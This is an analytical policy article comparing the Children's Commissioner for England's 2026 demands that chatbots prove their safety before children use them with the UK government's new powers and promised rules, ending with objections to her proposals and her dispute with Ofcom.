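In her May 2026 response to the consultation, De Souza asked the government to pass a law keeping every chatbot away from under-18s until its maker had proved it safe. By early December ministers had wide new powers over chatbots and had promised several rules, but none was in force.

### Her demands and her two tests

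The Children's Commissioner for England asked for three changes:

1. New legislation should bring all AI products, content and companies under online safety law and UK product safety standards.
2. A new regulatory framework should help AI companies to comply.
3. AI companies should have to prove that they are safe and supportive for children before they can reach the UK market or children in the UK.

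In her third demand, the Commissioner probably means to keep unproven chatbots only from children, since the rest of her response is about a minimum age of 18. Read literally, the demand could keep them from adults too.

The Online Safety Act mostly deals with kinds of content, but de Souza also wants chatbots to meet product safety rules. A toy maker has to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, and she wants companies to do something similar for chatbots, including for hazards that come from their design.

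She judges any new technology by two tests, whether it is proven safe and whether it benefits children's wellbeing. She uses these instead of weighing benefits against risks, partly because she distrusts the government's list of benefits. The consultation paper gave sharing songs on SoundCloud as an example of children's creativity, and she pointed out that SoundCloud's terms require UK users to be at least 16. She also refuses to weigh business costs, lost revenue or lost innovation against children's safety. But costs can affect children too. If proof requires an expensive study, OpenAI can pay for one more easily than a small company that makes a reading app for dyslexic children.

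Her proposed process for online services, which she would also apply to AI, starts with a risk assessment of a service's features as well as its content. Ofcom and her office would list risky features, and an independent body would write criteria for age ratings. A service with little or no risk would need no age limit. Any other service would have to use highly effective age assurance to keep out under-18s, and app stores, devices and internet providers would check ages as well. She calls this an "emergency measure" that would end for each service once it had shown it was safe.

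De Souza doesn't say how much evidence would count as proof. She accepts that nobody can remove every risk, but she gives no acceptable failure rate. She also gives two different conditions for lifting the limit. In her foreword, a company may either remove a risky feature or "genuinely mitigate" its harm, but elsewhere in the response it has to remove the feature.

### What two chatbots would have to show

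Whether risky features must be removed or only mitigated could decide whether a homework chatbot passes. A maths tutor for 13-year-olds, for example, might remember each pupil's mistakes and ask questions instead of giving answers. De Souza included personalisation, memory and asking questions back among the features she called risky, and removing all three would leave little of the tutor.

If mitigation is enough, the company could restrict the chatbot's memory to schoolwork, end the session when the exercise is finished and make the chatbot decline other subjects. It would then have to show that these limits work. Testers could pose as pupils and try to get the chatbot to talk about sex, self-harm or loneliness, and others could measure how often it gets the maths wrong. The company would also need a way to alert an adult to a worrying message. For the wellbeing test, it could run a trial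 comparing pupils who use the tutor with pupils who don't. It could probably do all this within a school year.

A romantic companion would find the Commissioner's test much harder to pass, and in practice the test amounts to a ban. The company can't remove the affection, flattery and memory for intimate conversations, because they are what it sells. It would have to show that teenagers who spent months with an artificial boyfriend did not withdraw from their friends and were better off for having used it. No company seems to have such evidence, and collecting it would mean giving the product to teenagers first. Even excellent results might not help, because she has a separate rule against emotional support from AI.

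ChatGPT can act as a tutor or as a boyfriend. OpenAI would have to pass the tests that apply to an AI tutor and also show that ChatGPT reliably refuses to role-play as a boyfriend when the user is a child.

### The powers ministers took in April 2026

The government had already promised in February to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act, and de Souza had welcomed the plan. On 2 March, two ministers told peers that the Act's application to generative AI was "uneven" and proposed a power to bring the unregulated services under it by regulation (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

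Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted a criminal offence instead. On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation, and the offence was not in the final Act. The new AI offences described in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) cover tools that generate child abuse images or fake intimate images, not chatbots in general. Under Kidron's offence, companies could have been prosecuted without ministers first having to write regulations. But regulation is closer to what de Souza wants, since it can require a company to assess its chatbot before a child uses it.

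Two Acts became law on 29 April. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes listed in that Act. An AI service is any internet service that can generate AI content, including one-to-one companion apps. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to ministers' use of such wide-ranging powers.

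But this power is narrow for de Souza's purposes. Encouraging suicide is a priority offence, so regulations could cover a chatbot that urged a child to take their own life. They could not cover one that gave crash-diet tips to a girl with anorexia, or told a boy it was jealous of his friends, because neither is a crime. The Act also forbids ministers from using the power to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm.

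The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 suits her demands better. It lets the Secretary of State require providers to block or restrict children's access to an internet service, or to particular features of it, to protect them from a risk of harm, even if nothing illegal is involved. Regulations can limit the hours a child spends on a service, make exceptions, refer to published standards and give a body discretion to make decisions. Ministers could probably use these powers, without another Act, to bar under-18s from every chatbot except those a regulator had approved, which is most of what de Souza wants.

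They don't have to go that far. The Secretary of State must use the power after the consultation and have regard to the responses, but only has to make the rules he or she "considers appropriate". Osborne Clarke wrote in June that, on chatbots, the Crime and Policing Act "only lays the groundwork".

### What ministers decided to do with them

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the consultation, announced its first decisions on 15 June. The main one, described in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), was to ban social media for under-16s. DSIT also decided to bar under-18s from chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content" and to stop other chatbots from offering children sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. A 13-year-old would still be allowed to use a companion app that plays a boyfriend without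 sexual content.

In its July response to the consultation, the department made two more promises. Chatbots will have to introduce regular breaks for all under-18s, and an expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will help decide how long and how frequent these should be. The government will also act against chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice. It might ban children from some services if other measures fail. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt, and later regulations will define which others the measures cover.

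Breaks would only partly address the concerns the government had heard. In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, although respondents were not a representative sample. A break might help a child who has been using a chatbot for hours, but it doesn't change what the chatbot says when the child comes back, and the child could spend the break on a different chatbot. The government's pilots with about 300 teenagers tested curfews and limits on social media, not breaks from chatbots.

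The promise on mental health advice is closer to product safety law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can already act on chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, and it is reviewing how to regulate AI in healthcare. A companion app whose maker avoids such claims may fall outside the agency's remit, even if children use it as a therapist.

Later announcements focused on other issues. Lisa Nandy, the new Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, told the Commons on 8 September that the government would legislate to make phones and tablets protect children from nude images, and would require apps used by children to block nudity, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). These measures could affect companion apps that send pictures, but not those that send only text.

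On 8 December the government laid its first regulations under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) explains that from 26 May 2027 they raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16. They apply to platforms where users can view other users' content, which a one-to-one companion app does not have. The department also listed further regulations due by May 2027. These cover livestreaming and contact with strangers, curfews and autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds, and features that people can use without an account, but none is specifically about chatbots.

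The table compares de Souza's demands with the position in early December 2026.

| What de Souza wants | What the government has done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All AI under online safety law | Taken a power to extend the duties on illegal content to AI services | Power in force, regulations still to come |
| Product safety standards for AI | Begun a review of AI in healthcare | Under review, health products only |
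| A framework to help companies comply | Taken a power to let Ofcom write guidance or a code for AI services | Power in force, no code |
| No access for under-18s until the maker proves safety | Decided to bar them from sexualised chatbots and sexual role-play | Promised |
| No emotional support from AI | Decided on breaks and action against harmful mental health advice | Promised |

Ministers do not seem to have published draft regulations for any of the promised chatbot rules. The Crime and Policing Act gives them until 31 December 2026 to lay draft regulations on illegal AI content or report their progress to Parliament. The July response promised further regulations within a year, so the rules on breaks and sexual content should reach Parliament by July 2027.

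The government has accepted a burden of proof similar to the one de Souza wants, but for livestreaming and contact with strangers. It will restrict both unless it is satisfied that a service can manage them safely for children, "with the onus on industry" to make the case. It has not offered to do the same for chatbots that mimic friendship.

### Objections to her demands

Her first demand may put chatbots under a law that doesn't suit them. Rei-Anderson objects that the Online Safety Act exists to limit the spread of content, and this applies with some force to the new power, which extends only the duties on illegal material. De Souza partly answers the objection, because she also wants companies to assess the risks of their features "in isolation of content". A company would then have to examine whether its chatbot's displays of jealousy make children dependent, whatever words it uses.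 The Act does not yet work like that, so her demand requires substantially rewriting it, not just extending the list of regulated services.

The framework to help companies comply could repeat a fault in Ofcom's codes. Following the codes counts as compliance, so companies have little reason to deal with a risk the codes leave out. De Souza thinks the children's code favours companies too much, and she would need to explain how a framework designed to support them would avoid the same fault.

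Most objections are to the age limit. If children lose access to well-known chatbots, some will look for obscure ones with weaker safeguards. De Souza concedes that age limits in general carry this risk, and adds that a child who gets into trouble on a forbidden service may be too frightened to tell a parent. She proposes applying the same rules to every service with similar risks and making app stores and internet providers enforce them. This might work against companion apps but would do little about AI models that a teenager can download and run on a laptop.

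Some children will also get past the checks. The July response cites an Internet Matters finding that 32% of children admitted to bypassing an age check, most often by entering a false date of birth. Highly effective age assurance would stop children from getting in with a false date of birth, but not necessarily with a borrowed account. De Souza thinks a rule can still work when some children evade it, which seems right as long as most children stay out.

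The age checks would apply to adults too. DCMS's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) says many social media users won't have to do anything new, for example because their account is more than 16 years old. ChatGPT opened in 2022, so none of its accounts are that old, and chatbot users would have to rely on other evidence, such as a credit card or a face scan.

An age limit would also take away tools that many children use for schoolwork. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

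De Souza replies that a parent who has to become a technology expert to protect a child "has been failed by the regulatory system". She has a good point about companion apps, because many parents don't know that their child uses one, and they can't set controls on an app they have never heard of. Ambrose has the better case on homework tools, because their benefits are easier to see and a company can remove sexual role-play without removing help with homework.

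### Her dispute with Ofcom

De Souza wants Ofcom to run the new regime, although she thinks it has underused the powers it already has. Her main evidence is that Ofcom's register of risks lists livestreaming, disappearing messages, pairing with strangers and location sharing as dangers to children, yet its children's codes did not include safety measures for them. Ofcom has been strengthening its codes, as its *Online Safety* (2025) sets out. For example, it proposed human moderators for livestreams, but de Souza doubts they can do much about something happening live.

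Under her burden-of-proof test, the Commissioner wants companies to prove their safety "to the public and the UK government", but Ofcom has refused to show her their risk assessments. Outsiders cannot check safety claims if only the company and Ofcom have seen the evidence. Ofcom may have good reason to be careful, because a candid assessment could show an abuser where a service is weakest. That is a reason not to publish the assessment in full, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a public official who could read it in confidence. The summaries that Ofcom expects from the largest services will help only a little, because many companion apps are too small to have to publish one or are outside the Act.

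The Commissioner's complaint that Ofcom underuses its powers is stronger for social media than for chatbots, because Ofcom still has little or no power over many chatbots. DCMS has promised Ofcom an extra £20 million next year from industry fees, but Ofcom cannot enforce the new chatbot rules until ministers make them.
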